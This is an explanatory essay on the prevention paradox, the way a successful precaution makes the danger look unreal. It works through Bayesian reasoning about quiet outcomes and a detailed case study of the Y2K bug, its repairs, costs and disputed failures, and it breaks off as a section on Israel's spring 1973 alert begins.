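# The prevention paradox: when an averted threat is taken for a false alarm

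## What the prevention paradox is, and why a quiet outcome proves little

The prevention paradox is that a successful precaution tends to make the danger look as if it had never been real. If the precaution works, the harm doesn't happen, and people who see no harm start to wonder whether the precaution was needed. This argument comes up wherever somebody takes expensive or disruptive action early. People have had it about the repair of computers before the year 2000, the ozone treaty, military alerts and the lockdowns of 2020, and they are now having it about artificial intelligence.

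Suppose a plumber tells a homeowner that the old pipe in the loft will burst in the coming winter's frost. The homeowner buys insulation and wraps the pipe, and in spring the loft is dry. The dry loft alone doesn't show whether the insulation was worth buying.

The loft could have stayed dry for three reasons. The pipe may have been so weak that the frost would have split it without the insulation. That is an *averted threat*, a real danger that would have caused harm but for the precaution. Or the pipe may have been sound enough to last the winter bare, in which case the plumber raised a *false alarm*, a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. People tend to forget the third possibility, that the pipe was as weak as the plumber thought but the winter was mild. That is a *postponed threat*, a real danger that did not arrive when expected, for reasons other than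 the precaution. The insulation made no difference this year, but it may in the next hard frost.

What sets these histories apart is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the homeowner had not taken the precaution. Nobody gets to see it. (A *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, is easier to work with. If the pipe splits while the homeowner happens to be standing next to the stopcock, there is at least a split pipe to look at afterwards.)

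Definitions of a false alarm often ignore what would have happened without preventive action. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, defines a false alarm as "An event that does not occur when a warning is issued." By that definition, a warning that a pipe will burst is a false alarm even if insulation is the only reason it didn't. The definition is workable for tornado warnings because taking shelter doesn't affect whether a tornado comes. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) report that the US National Weather Service's false alarm rate for tornado warnings was 0.76 in 2003, meaning that only about one warning in four was followed by a verified tornado. They argue that even for tornadoes, the usual metrics misstate the number of actual false alarms. For a danger that people can prevent, the same rate would count every complete success as a false alarm.

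### Rose's paradox, and how the name moved

The term "prevention paradox" has an older meaning in epidemiology. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced it in a 1981 article on preventing heart disease, to describe how a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part.

Rose later illustrated the arithmetic behind this with Down's syndrome. In his data, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per thousand births, but they had 78% of all babies and therefore about half of those with the syndrome. Mothers of 40 and over had a far higher individual risk but accounted for only 13% of cases. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (2022) gives the now common summary that most of the burden of some diseases comes from people at low or moderate risk because there are so many of them. Preventing most cases therefore means intervening with many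 people who would have been fine anyway.

Nobody is mistaken in Rose's paradox, since the participant who thinks "this will probably do nothing for me" is right. In the newer sense, an observer looks back and wrongly denies that the danger was real. In both senses, prevention is thankless. Rose remarked that preventive medicine produces few grateful patients, since a success there is a non-event. *The paradox of prevention* makes the same complaint about television and public gratitude. Patients remember the name of the doctor who treated them, but few people think about the serious injuries they have not had.

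The newer meaning spread with COVID-19. The German virologist Christian Drosten gave a newspaper interview in April 2020 that became a standard reference for it, and in July a health-policy article, *COVID-19*, called the hidden and undervalued benefits of the shutdowns a modern example of Rose's paradox. The comparison is a stretch, since Rose's point was about how a benefit is divided among individuals, but it shows that the meaning of the name was changing. Both senses are still in use. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, from October 2026, uses Rose's. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of pandemics*, use the newer one and add an explanation of how the mistake comes about.

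Contreras and colleagues begin with diseases that put a large share of their victims in intensive care. Hospitals then overflow even when only a small part of the population is ill at once, so authorities who want to prevent that must keep infections very low from early on. At such low levels hardly anyone has a sick friend, and people can mistake that for proof of overreaction. By contrast, nobody tries to suppress the common cold, and everybody has friends who catch it. Contreras and colleagues point out that people may therefore see the weakest signs of danger in the regions where the measures work best. This mistake doesn't require stupidity or bad faith, because people are generalising from those they know, which usually works well enough.

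Roughly the same idea has several other names. The closest synonym is "preparedness paradox", which also had an earlier meaning. General Omar Bradley used the phrase before a US Senate subcommittee in 1949 to describe the dilemma of military planners, who could bankrupt the country by preparing but could not do their job without preparing.

A "self-defeating prophecy" is a prediction that stops itself from coming true. The term is broader than "prevention paradox" because it includes predictions that involve no danger, as when a company announces next year's model and thereby spoils its sales forecast for this year's. It also applies whether or not anyone misreads the result afterwards. In April 2020, the philosopher Maarten Boudry connected self-defeating predictions with this misreading in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*. Epidemiologists who predict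 mass death hope to be wrong and try to prevent it, and if they succeed, sceptics say that it was never going to be so bad.

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this the prophet's paradox in a 2025 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Prophet's Paradox*. The more people believe the prophet beforehand, he argues, the less they credit the prophet afterwards. He asks how much credit the captain of the *Titanic* would have got for avoiding the iceberg, and he counts the ozone treaty among the successes that critics have recast as exaggerated threats. He also argues that if voters reward leaders for handling emergencies and not for avoiding them, leaders will let emergencies happen, and each success may make the next necessary measure harder to pass. That last step is a prediction about how people behave, and logic alone cannot establish it.

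### The same problem in intelligence work

Intelligence officers had encountered this problem long before the pandemic. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) quotes the American intelligence officer Mary McCarthy, who remarked in 1994 that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". A good warning gives decision-makers time to avert, soften or deter the threat, and afterwards there is nothing to show that the warning was right.

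McCarthy's "most" is hard to check because nobody has a count of the warnings that worked. Intelligence successes are much less visible than failures and often stay classified, as Ikani notes, so scholars have built the field on studies of disasters such as Pearl Harbor, the Yom Kippur War and the attacks of September 11.

Ikani complains that scholars sort warnings into successes and failures without defining either word, and proposes grading each warning on three dimensions instead. The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension is whether the warning reached the people who could act. The political dimension is whether those people took it seriously, or at least dismissed it on its merits. The five grades on each dimension are full success, near success, a mixed result, significant failure and complete failure. A warning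 can do well on one dimension and badly on another. If analysts spot the threat and pass the warning upwards but a minister ignores it, calling the whole process a failure leads reformers to fix the wrong part.

Whether the feared event happened does not determine whether a warning succeeded. Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a success, although the invasion went ahead, because the White House received, understood and accepted them. Washington also warned the French and German governments, but they remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered American intelligence on Iraq two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had to take a long overland route out. An earlier warning that proved wrong can therefore make a later one less credible, at least to allies who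 already suspected political manipulation.

The typology solves about half of the problem. Anyone with access to the memos and minutes can assign the process and political grades, whatever happened afterwards. The analytical grade depends on whether the analysts judged the threat correctly. That is easy to settle for Ukraine, because Russia invaded, but it remains in dispute when the threat never materialised.

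### How far a quiet outcome should move a belief

Some arithmetic helps here. Let an observer begin with a 50% belief that the threat is real, and assume that a false alarm always ends quietly. Write *q* for the chance of a quiet outcome if the threat *is* real, taking the precaution into account. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, then gives

belief after quiet = (0.5 × *q*) / (0.5 × *q* + 0.5 × 1) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

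Everything hangs on *q*.

| What the observer assumes about the precaution | Chance of quiet from a real threat (*q*) | Belief in the threat after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It was strong | 95% | about 49% |
| The observer forgets that there was one | 10% | about 9% |
| It was weak, and a real threat would get past it half the time | 50% | about 33% |

A homeowner who trusts the insulation should hardly change their mind about whether the pipe is weak when spring comes, since the loft was almost certain to stay dry either way. A neighbour who has forgotten about the insulation reasons that a weak pipe would very probably have burst, sees that it didn't, and moves from even odds to ten to one against the pipe being weak. The neighbour's arithmetic is correct, and the only error is the value of *q*. Over a series of such alarms, the two people's estimates would move further apart.

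The 33% row matters just as much, because it supports the sceptic. If a precaution was only half effective, a real threat had a decent chance of becoming apparent anyway, and the fact that none did is evidence that the threat wasn't real. So the prevention paradox does not justify ignoring every quiet outcome. People who argue about an averted threat are usually arguing about both how dangerous it was and how well the precaution worked. A sceptic who thinks the precaution was feeble is consistent in taking the quiet as a sign that there was little to fear. Such a sceptic may be wrong about the precaution, but has still taken it into account.

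In terms of odds, a quiet outcome multiplies the odds that the threat was real by *q*. Since *q* can never be more than 1, a quiet outcome can lower belief in the threat or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Only a flood would prove the plumber right, and a flood would mean that the insulation had failed. Boudry's title makes sense because the better the containment, the closer *q* gets to 1 and the less anyone learns.

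### The opposite error

The fact that nothing happened doesn't prove that a precaution worked. A homeowner who nails a horseshoe over the loft hatch for luck may also have a dry loft in spring.

This error can be large even when the precaution is a good one. Suppose 200 homes get the plumber's warning and half of their pipes are weak. Of the 100 weak pipes, 10 would survive this winter without insulation, the insulation saves another 85, and 5 burst despite it. All 100 sound pipes hold. That leaves 195 dry lofts, of which 100 are false alarms (51%), 85 are averted threats (44%) and 10 are postponed threats (5%). Although an insulated weak pipe has a 95% chance of surviving the winter, a homeowner who sees a dry loft and says "the insulation saved us" is wrong more often than right. The horseshoe saves no pipes, so the proper value of *q* for it is 10%, and in that case the neighbour's answer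 of 9% is correct.

The term "prevention paradox" makes the error easier to commit, because calling something a case of it asserts that the danger was real and that the precaution stopped it, which is what a critic wants to see shown. Anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen can use the phrase, and so can anyone who sold the precaution. Boudry concedes that the epidemiologists' forecasts may have been wrong, through a faulty assumption or a modelling error. He insists only that a critic of lockdown should look at the deaths that would have occurred without it, not at the actual toll. That is the right comparison, and defenders of a precaution should make it too, by estimating the harm that was avoided and giving some grounds for believing the estimate.

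Whether a precaution averted a real threat and whether it was worth taking are separate questions. A precaution can prevent a real harm and still impose burdens greater than that harm.

### Evidence that can separate the cases

An observer needs evidence that would look different depending on whether the threat was real. A quiet outcome looks almost the same either way, but a crack in the pipe is useful evidence if the plumber photographed it before wrapping the pipe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors find cracks in six out of ten weak pipes and one out of ten sound pipes. Finding a crack then multiplies the odds of a real threat by six, whereas the dry loft multiplied them by 0.95. If the odds start even, the two pieces of evidence together raise the probability of a real threat to about 85%.

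Faults found beforehand are probably the most convincing evidence, because they exist whether or not the harm ever comes. The programmers who repaired date faults before the year 2000 could point to such faults. But a fault may not lead to disaster. A cracked pipe might drip into a bucket for years, and a homeowner might have paid less by waiting until the first drip to call a plumber.

Another way to judge a precaution is to find an *untreated comparison*, a similar house, country or firm that took little or no precaution. If the bare pipe next door burst in the same frost, the insulation looks sensible. Boudry describes northern Italy as this kind of comparison for the rest of Europe in early 2020, because it was about ten days ahead on the same epidemic curve and showed other countries where they were heading. Comparisons can mislead when the untreated case differs in a way that matters,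 such as having a newer pipe or a warmer loft. They can also mislead when the precaution protects the untreated case too. A neighbour who does nothing may avoid a burst pipe because warmth from the house next door keeps the shared wall above freezing, which makes the precaution look useless.

Where no untreated case exists, as with the planet's ozone layer, researchers can model what would have happened without action. How far to trust the result depends on whether the model has passed tests against observations. The reasoning can become circular, because researchers often use the same model to predict a harm and later to estimate how much of it was prevented. If the model exaggerated the danger, it will exaggerate the success by the same amount.

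With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, the sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects such as fluoridation, DDT and birth control pills, to find which early features best distinguished the true warnings from the false alarms. He looked at where each alarm started, its main sponsors' biases and the kind of media coverage it got. Such research can help the observer adjust the initial 50% by showing that warnings of a certain type have a good or bad record, but it cannot show what would have happened in any one case.

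If the threat was a person or a government, the adversary's own records may provide one more source of evidence. A dated order to attack, followed by an order calling it off, comes closer to showing what would have happened without the alert than anything else on this list. Such records can also separate an attack that the alert deterred from one that the planners postponed for their own reasons, which neither a model nor a comparison does well. But armies draw up plans for wars they never start, so a plan alone proves little without evidence of a decision to attack. Archives also tend to stay closed for decades, so they usually open too late to help the people who have to judge the next alarm.

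## The year 2000 computer bug: what was repaired, and whether it had to be

In the late 1990s, engineers, auditors and governments warned that many computers would fail at midnight on 1 January 2000, perhaps disrupting electricity, banking and air travel. Companies and governments spent years, and probably several hundred billion dollars, on *remediation*, which meant finding and repairing the date faults in advance. Very little broke at midnight. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reports that officials in Washington were fielding questions about whether the predictions of disaster were overblown less than 12 hours after the new year reached the American mainland. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, said of the telecommunications and finance industries that, without the repairs, "Their systems would simply have not functioned."

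He may have been right, but the fact that little went wrong at midnight couldn't prove it. The evidence is still better here than in most such cases, because engineers recorded faults they found beforehand and some countries did much less repair work than others.

### A subtraction that goes wrong

Programmers in the 1960s often kept data on punched cards, which had only 80 columns. They saved two columns by writing a year as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. This was sensible at the time, and hardly anyone expected the programs to be running decades later.

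Take a program that works out a customer's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For somebody born in 1965 it computes

in 1999: 99 − 65 = 34

in 2000: 00 − 65 = −65

The right answer in 2000 is 35. How much the mistake matters depends on the rest of the program, which may stop with an error, pass −65 on to another system, or drop the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as 65. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) describes how the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera took a child born in 1995 to be 95 and denied the parents a family subsidy.

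Two-digit years also caused errors when systems compared dates. In 1997, a card valid until 2000 carried the expiry year 00, and a faulty shop card machine rejected it as expired because 0 is less than 97. Any system that handled future dates could therefore fail years before 2000.

Programmers also had to look for several related faults. The clocks in some personal computers could not pass from 1999 to 2000 and jumped back to 1980 or 1994. Some programs used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. And some programmers knew that century years are not usually leap years, but not that every fourth one is, so their software had no 29 February in 2000. (Programmers who had never heard of either rule got it right.)

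People were most frightened by the computers inside machinery. Factories, power stations and buildings relied on small controllers, often with undocumented software, and nobody knew how many of them used the date for anything important.

### Four digits, or a guess at the century

The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. The subtraction then became 2000 − 1965 = 35, and the century was no longer ambiguous. But every program, file and connected system that shared those dates had to change together, sometimes along a chain of suppliers.

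A cheaper repair, called windowing, left the two digits in the data and added a rule for guessing the century. A program might treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It then reads 00 as 2000 and 65 as 1965, and gets 35 again. The guess is wrong for dates outside the chosen range, so somebody born in 1915 appears to have been born in 2015, and when 2020 arrives the program reads it as 1920. Two connected systems with different ranges may also read the same digits differently, one taking 30 as 1930 and the other as 2030. Windowing only postponed the fault, and Thomas says nobody knows how many such systems have yet to reach the end of their range.

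Many firms replaced the whole system, which suppliers and consultants tended to recommend because they earned more from it. Others, particularly outside the United States, set the computer's clock back some years.

### What it cost

Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but adds that this figure is "not well evidenced". The caveat is fair, since several rival estimates appear in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which oversaw the preparations.

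| Who made the estimate | What it covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | United States | about 100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | 134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | 150 to 225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | 320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 billion |

The top of Thomas's range therefore matches a journalist's figure. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, put private spending worldwide at only $200 billion. The estimators had no common method, and many organisations simply estimated a dollar per line of code. The Commerce Department thought some of the spending went on new equipment that firms would have bought a few years later anyway.

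The Australian figure of A$12 billion is no more certain. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) suspects that it is too high, since the federal government spent only A$544 million on its own programme and was more systematic than most. He also argues that most of the money was wasted, but if the total was lower, so was the amount wasted.

Neither writer came to the subject neutral. Thomas led international year 2000 services at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years and later audited the repair programme of Britain's air traffic service. Quiggin wrote newspaper columns in 1999 arguing that the bug might never cause problems.

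### The faults that tests uncovered

Thomas's best evidence comes from organisations that moved their clocks forward to see what would happen. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its assembly plant at Sterling Heights and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system locked up, so that nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have worked out what to pay people. A Swedish nuclear utility ran a similar test in 1998. The reactor's computers didn't recognise 1 January 2000 and shut the reactor down. (Thomas took that story from a web page of collected reports, so it is less secure than Chrysler's, which came from the company's chairman.)

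Visa found that about 10% of its card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999. It asked banks to temporarily stop issuing such cards, then prepared to fine banks that were slow to fix the machines. These faults were present before 2000, so consultants cannot have invented the whole problem.

These examples don't establish how bad the New Year would have been without repairs. Chrysler's staff would presumably have forced a door open. A reactor that shuts itself down when its computers malfunction is behaving safely, though losing several at once in midwinter would have noticeably affected a country's electricity supply. Thomas also mentions an error on BP's oil platforms. BP told the consultants who found it that the error justified the entire programme. Thomas heard this from the consultants, who worked for him.

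The food company Kraft provides the most useful numbers, because it counted the working controllers as well as the faulty ones. It tested 832 controllers and found that 83 used dates. About 4% of those 83, or three controllers, had a date fault. Whether the testing was worthwhile depends on what those three controllers did. Kraft regarded all three as critical, because a line that might be undercooking food has to be stopped and the food thrown away.

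Kraft's low rate turned out to be typical, or even high. The Senate committee recorded that in late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, after more testing, the forecast was 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. So before the year 2000 began, testing paid for with some of the repair money had shown that the danger that caused the most alarm was much smaller than feared.

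### Fifteen reactors that did not shut down

Thomas also lists failures that occurred despite the repairs, beginning with "15 nuclear reactor shut-downs" in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. His source is a news page that its publisher later removed, and the records from January and February 2000 don't support this claim.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide*, published on 3 February 2000, lists no reactor shutdowns. It lists a calculation error at one Spanish nuclear plant, trouble getting into restricted areas at another, and a fault in a Japanese plant's weather monitoring. It doesn't mention Ukraine. *Year 2000 rolls smoothly by Soviet-designed reactors*, from the American reactor-safety programme INSP, includes Ukraine among the countries where the date passed smoothly. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems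 reported a European Atomic Forum count of 16 computer glitches at nuclear plants worldwide, mostly in monitoring and data transfer. Seven were in the United States, five in Japan, two in Spain and two in Britain. Someone may have mistaken a count of glitches for a count of shutdowns.

Some reports from the night do mention shutdowns. Computerworld's *U.S. Officials Cautious, Upbeat on Y2K Prospects* listed three in the United States and one in Japan. One of the American shutdowns followed a transformer problem, another followed a human error, and the third, at Catawba in North Carolina, followed a computer problem that officials had yet to explain. The report of a Japanese shutdown may refer to Fukushima Number 2, where, according to Computerworld's *Computer problems hit three Japan nuclear plants*, the display showing the position of the control rods failed because its clock had jumped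 to February 2036. Engineers reset it the same day. A spokesman for the American regulator told EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* (2000) that the bug had not disrupted the performance of any American plant. One or two shutdowns may have been date-related, but fifteen is not credible.

Most of the failures were small. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a hundred years' rental of one film, 800 slot machines stopped in Delaware, and the Hong Kong police lost the use of 18 breath-testing instruments for up to ten days. Some of the more serious failures came from the repairs. Because of a faulty fix, the Pentagon could not process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and it received only a little data from five satellites for several days afterwards. An Australian utility that had rushed in a replacement system could no longer bill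 its customers properly, ran out of money and had to be rescued by the state government.

### Sheffield

The clearest case of harm to people came from a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, in the north of England, that screened pregnant women for the risk of Down's syndrome. That risk rises steeply with the mother's age, as Rose's figures showed, so the laboratory's software combined her age with blood test results. From 1 January 2000 the software got the age wrong. In *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, Nick Chozos used the official inquiry to reconstruct what followed.

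Between January and late May the laboratory told 158 women at high risk that their risk was low, so they were not offered a diagnostic test. Two of them gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports about 150 wrong results and four births. The figure of two births is probably more accurate, because it comes from Chozos, who worked through the inquiry's own timeline.

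A member of the laboratory's staff had tested the program for year 2000 faults a few weeks earlier. In mid-January a nurse at another hospital noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back, and soon afterwards she found an older woman classed as low risk who should have counted as high risk on age alone. She rang the laboratory, where the person who had done the tests assured a colleague that everything was fine, and the colleague didn't log the call. A midwife at a third hospital raised the same worry in the spring and also made no progress for weeks. When staff examined the software in May, they found and fixed the bug in 37 minutes.

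The Sheffield case is a problem for both sides. It shows that an ordinary date fault in an ordinary program could do lasting harm. But the precaution had failed, and it had also made the staff less willing to believe a nurse who was right. The case is an equal problem for anyone who would have waited for faults to appear, because this one went unfound for almost five months, although it took only 37 minutes to repair.

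### The case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin does not deny that the fault existed, but he argues that the English-speaking countries grossly overestimated it and should have chosen *fix on failure* for most systems, repairing them only after they went wrong. He points out that software goes wrong all the time and that organisations have long known how to cope. Where failure would be intolerable, competent engineers build in an independent backup or make the machine fail safely, as a level-crossing barrier drops when it loses power. A device that needed the correct date to work would also have failed whenever somebody changed its battery.

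His main evidence is Italy. The Italian government's committee on the problem did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Foreign observers expected trouble. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, includes forecasts by the consultancy Gartner, which sorted countries into four groups. Gartner expected 15% of companies and government agencies in the best-prepared group to suffer at least one failure in an essential system. The figure was 33% for Italy's group, 50% for Germany's and Japan's, and 66% for Russia's. In November a British body advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year.

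In Italy, courthouses in Naples and Venice had date errors, a court in Bari lost its 1999 data, 20 small town governments had problems, and there were some oddities in telephone billing. These problems do not appear to have affected a third of the country's organisations. The senators later admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

Small firms, schools and other organisations that had done little also reopened in January with few problems. Ross Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, had reached a similar view three weeks before the new year, without the benefit of hindsight. Anderson, a computer security researcher, sat on the committee that checked Cambridge University, a loose federation of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. Their work included treating patients, running particle accelerators and operating what were in effect small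 hotels. None of the bugs found there would have seriously disrupted the university, even if everyone had ignored them until January. Anderson had earlier taken the threat seriously. In 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at around 5%, and the bug was one reason he had bought a secluded house with a well and a wood-fired stove.

Quiggin also argues that there was enough evidence to judge the threat before the deadline. Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000. That implies about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he reasons, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

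This argument is weaker than it looks. Systems that look ahead, such as payroll and accounts, would show their faults in 1999, but a factory controller that reads only the current date would not show any until midnight on 31 December, when Gartner expected a spike in embedded failures. Firms had also been repairing the systems due to fail soonest, so repairs explained some of the quiet in 1999. Some systems did fail that year. In December, card machines made by Racal and supplied by HSBC began rejecting cards all over Britain because they looked four working days ahead, and retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales. Still, some badly prepared organisations had started their 2000 financial year without much trouble, which should have led forecasters to lower the estimate.

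Quiggin's argument from earlier leap years is weaker. He infers from the lack of publicity that their date errors were too minor to report, but a date fault in a controller could be serious without being widely reported. Thomas quotes an account of an aluminium plant whose controllers subtracted 366 from 366 on the last day of 1996, got zero where the program needed a positive number, and shut everything down, damaging equipment. Engineers at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time to override the same software by hand.

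### Who would have taken the blame

Quiggin uses managers' incentives to explain why few people objected if so much of the work was unnecessary. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get modest credit for saving money, and all the blame if anything then broke. Recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, because the absence of failures would be taken as proof of good work, and nobody was likely to sue a company for having been too careful.

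American law increased the difference, because jurors are hard on a company that knew of a small risk and ignored it, and any juror could understand this one. Congress evidently saw the danger of lawsuits too, since it passed an act in July 1999 to discourage frivolous ones over the bug. Thomas, on the other side of the argument, describes the same pressure. By 1997 most auditors wanted assurances that every critical system would work before they would approve a company's accounts. Some suppliers exploited this by refusing to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock, which forced customers to buy replacements.

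The alarm was not entirely confined to English-speaking countries, though Quiggin thinks it was and that the threat of lawsuits also helps to explain why. The Cooperation Center calculated how much 50 countries had spent per telephone line, using lines as a rough stand-in for computers. Sweden spent the most, at $318 a line, compared with about $195 in the United States. Some analysts told the senators that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States. Lawsuits can't have been the main reason for the spending in those three countries. An incentive to overspend also doesn't prove that people overspent, since they had the same incentive to make the repairs that were needed.

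His point about credit is stronger. Advocates of repair could claim to have been right whatever happened, since they could take a quiet New Year as a sign that the work had succeeded and a bad one as a sign that the world had done too little of it. Koskinen would have given reporters the same answer on the first morning whether he was right or wrong. As in the earlier probability example, that reasoning holds only if the precaution was strong. It was reasonable to assume this of a bank that had spent years on repairs, but much less reasonable to assume it of an Italian town hall.

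### Why the countries that did less came through

Defenders of the repairs have offered several explanations for the quiet in Italy and elsewhere, and they are not equally good.

The strongest explanation is that suppliers repaired their products for every customer. When the maker of a hospital scanner writes a patch, hospitals in Milan and Boston both get it. Anderson's survey found that makers had patched all the major equipment with date faults at Cambridge in time, including scanners. If this explanation is right, the failures in 2000 should have clustered in software written for a single customer, which no supplier was fixing for anyone else. The Cooperation Center's list does contain several such failures: a temperature monitor built for one Venezuelan aluminium plant, a financial package written inside the Zambian government, and a custom system at a small department in Zimbabwe. Sheffield's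 program was also written in-house. These cases fit the explanation, but they are few and the list is incomplete.

Quiggin reasonably replies that, according to the official story, people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and a patch from abroad can't have done that for the Italians. If waiting for other people's patches was enough, why didn't Australia wait too? One reason is that waiting looked dangerous at the time. In 1996 experts expected the price of repairs to rise from a dollar or two per line of code to more than four dollars by 1998, as programmers became scarce.

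In fact the price fell to a few pennies a line, because automated tools became very good at the job. This is the basis of another reply, that late starters did the same work for less money. A million-line program would have cost $1 million to $2 million to repair in 1996, but about $30,000 at three cents a line. Comparing countries by spending can therefore be badly misleading. According to one forecaster's figures in the senators' 1999 report, work was in progress on 77% of Italian systems and 83% of American ones. The senators called such data imprecise at best, but if the figures are even roughly right, Italy was not an example of a country that made no repairs. Quiggin himself writes that the Italians worked on their critical systems. So Italy is evidence that a smaller, later effort could be enough, but little evidence of what would have happened with no effort.

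The senators reported that most international fixes were temporary and simply turned the clock back, which made some of the already cheap work abroad even cheaper. These fixes postponed the threat, and nothing dramatic seems to have followed.

The claim that other countries depended less on computers is fair for very poor countries but weak for Italy. Quiggin calls it absurd for a rich country, and adds that places with older machines should have had more date faults. The Cooperation Center tried to adjust for dependence using its index of telephone lines, which reduced the gap to $195 a line in the United States and $97 in Italy. That comparison covers only 1999, when Italy was busy and the Americans had already done much of their work, so it probably understates the difference over the whole period. Low automation did help in another way, because staff could still do the job by hand. A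 power station in Kazakhstan that could not afford new computers switched to manual control, with 250 devices to tend at each generating unit.

Another reply is that many faults went unreported, which is certainly true. The senators noticed that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had declared no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported many. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had year 2000 glitches, and the public had heard of almost none. But as Quiggin says, a fault that a firm repairs before anybody notices is a success for fix on failure. The reply holds only for faults that went unreported because nobody had recognised them, as in Sheffield, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

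### Real, worth repairing, worth checking everywhere

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three questions as one.

The fault was real. Test after test produced it, and it caused failures before, during and after the date change. Quiggin accepts this.

Repairing critical systems was very probably worthwhile. Banks, telephone companies and benefit offices calculated with dates constantly, and their errors would have appeared together, with too few programmers to fix them. The two sides are closer on this than they sound. In 2005 Quiggin recommended a "vigorous remediation effort" for essential systems and watchfulness elsewhere. Replying to readers in *Y2K*, twenty-five years after the event, he agreed that the repair work had been a success for programmers in big organisations whose essential systems needed correct dates. Thomas concedes that suppliers, headline writers and others exaggerated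 the threat to some extent, and that systems turned out to be less tightly linked than people had feared.

Checking everything was mostly not worthwhile. One Cambridge department tried to use the exercise to get a new microwave oven for its staffroom. Even the Cooperation Center, which was proud of the effort, complained that people too rarely asked "So what?" when told a device was not ready. In a machine with an embedded chip, "failure" often meant a wrong date in a log while the machine kept working. Such a fault is easy to see, does little harm and can wait a day for repair, so fixing the device on failure is reasonable, but that approach works badly for a screening program, where a wrong result looks just like a right one.

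But people had to check many devices to learn that most were harmless. A sensible programme would have tested samples, shared the results and stopped early. Firms made this harder by keeping their findings to themselves for fear of being sued. In October 1998 Congress passed a law to protect companies that disclosed such findings in good faith.

No one can say how much of the money was spent on critical systems and how much on trivial ones such as microwave ovens, so little evidence supports either Quiggin's claim that "most" of it was wasted or the senators' verdict that the spending was "indeed necessary". Quiggin says there was enough evidence for the sceptics' advice by early 1999. The International Data Corporation estimates that the United States spent about $34 billion that year, out of a total of $134 billion. If those two figures are comparable, following the advice from then on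 could have saved at most about a quarter of the American total.

### What people remembered

Hardly anyone in authority wanted to find out who had been right. Quiggin found that Australia's report on its A$12 billion of spending was 17 pages long and made no attempt to weigh costs against benefits. The American presidential council's final report was about 30 pages long and mostly described the council's own activities. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* thanked the thousands of people who had worked on the problem, then discussed lessons for modernising government. Officials who had spent the money had little reason to ask whether they should have, and most other people lost interest once the date had passed.

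People came to remember the bug differently depending on what they had been doing at the time. Writing 25 years later, Quiggin says that programmers in large organisations remember a huge and successful effort, small businesses remember one more thing to worry about, and the wider public remembers a panic and a false alarm. He adds that hardly anybody has changed their mind. This is one participant's impression, without a survey to support it, but Thomas, who disagrees with him about nearly everything else, had the same impression in 2017.

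By then, Thomas complained, people were citing the bug as a reason to ignore expert warnings in general, and warnings about climate change in particular. The comparison is poor even if the sceptics are right about the bug. Quiggin, a sceptic himself, draws the opposite lesson. Climate scientists have produced a large body of research over decades and governments have been slow to act on it, whereas governments spent billions on the year 2000 problem with almost no serious peer-reviewed research into how bad it was or whether a cheaper response would do.

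Thomas wants people to remember the episode as a near miss that should have changed how companies write software. He thinks little changed, perhaps because the repairs succeeded, since industries tend to reorganise only after a catastrophe.

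## The Israeli alert of spring 1973: deterred, postponed or never planned

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that an Egyptian attack was coming and began to prepare, but no attack came. Less than five months later, on the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked together and broke through Israel's thinly held front lines. Another government's intentions can't be tested in advance the way engineers could test a computer for date faults, and historians still disagree about what Egypt intended that spring.

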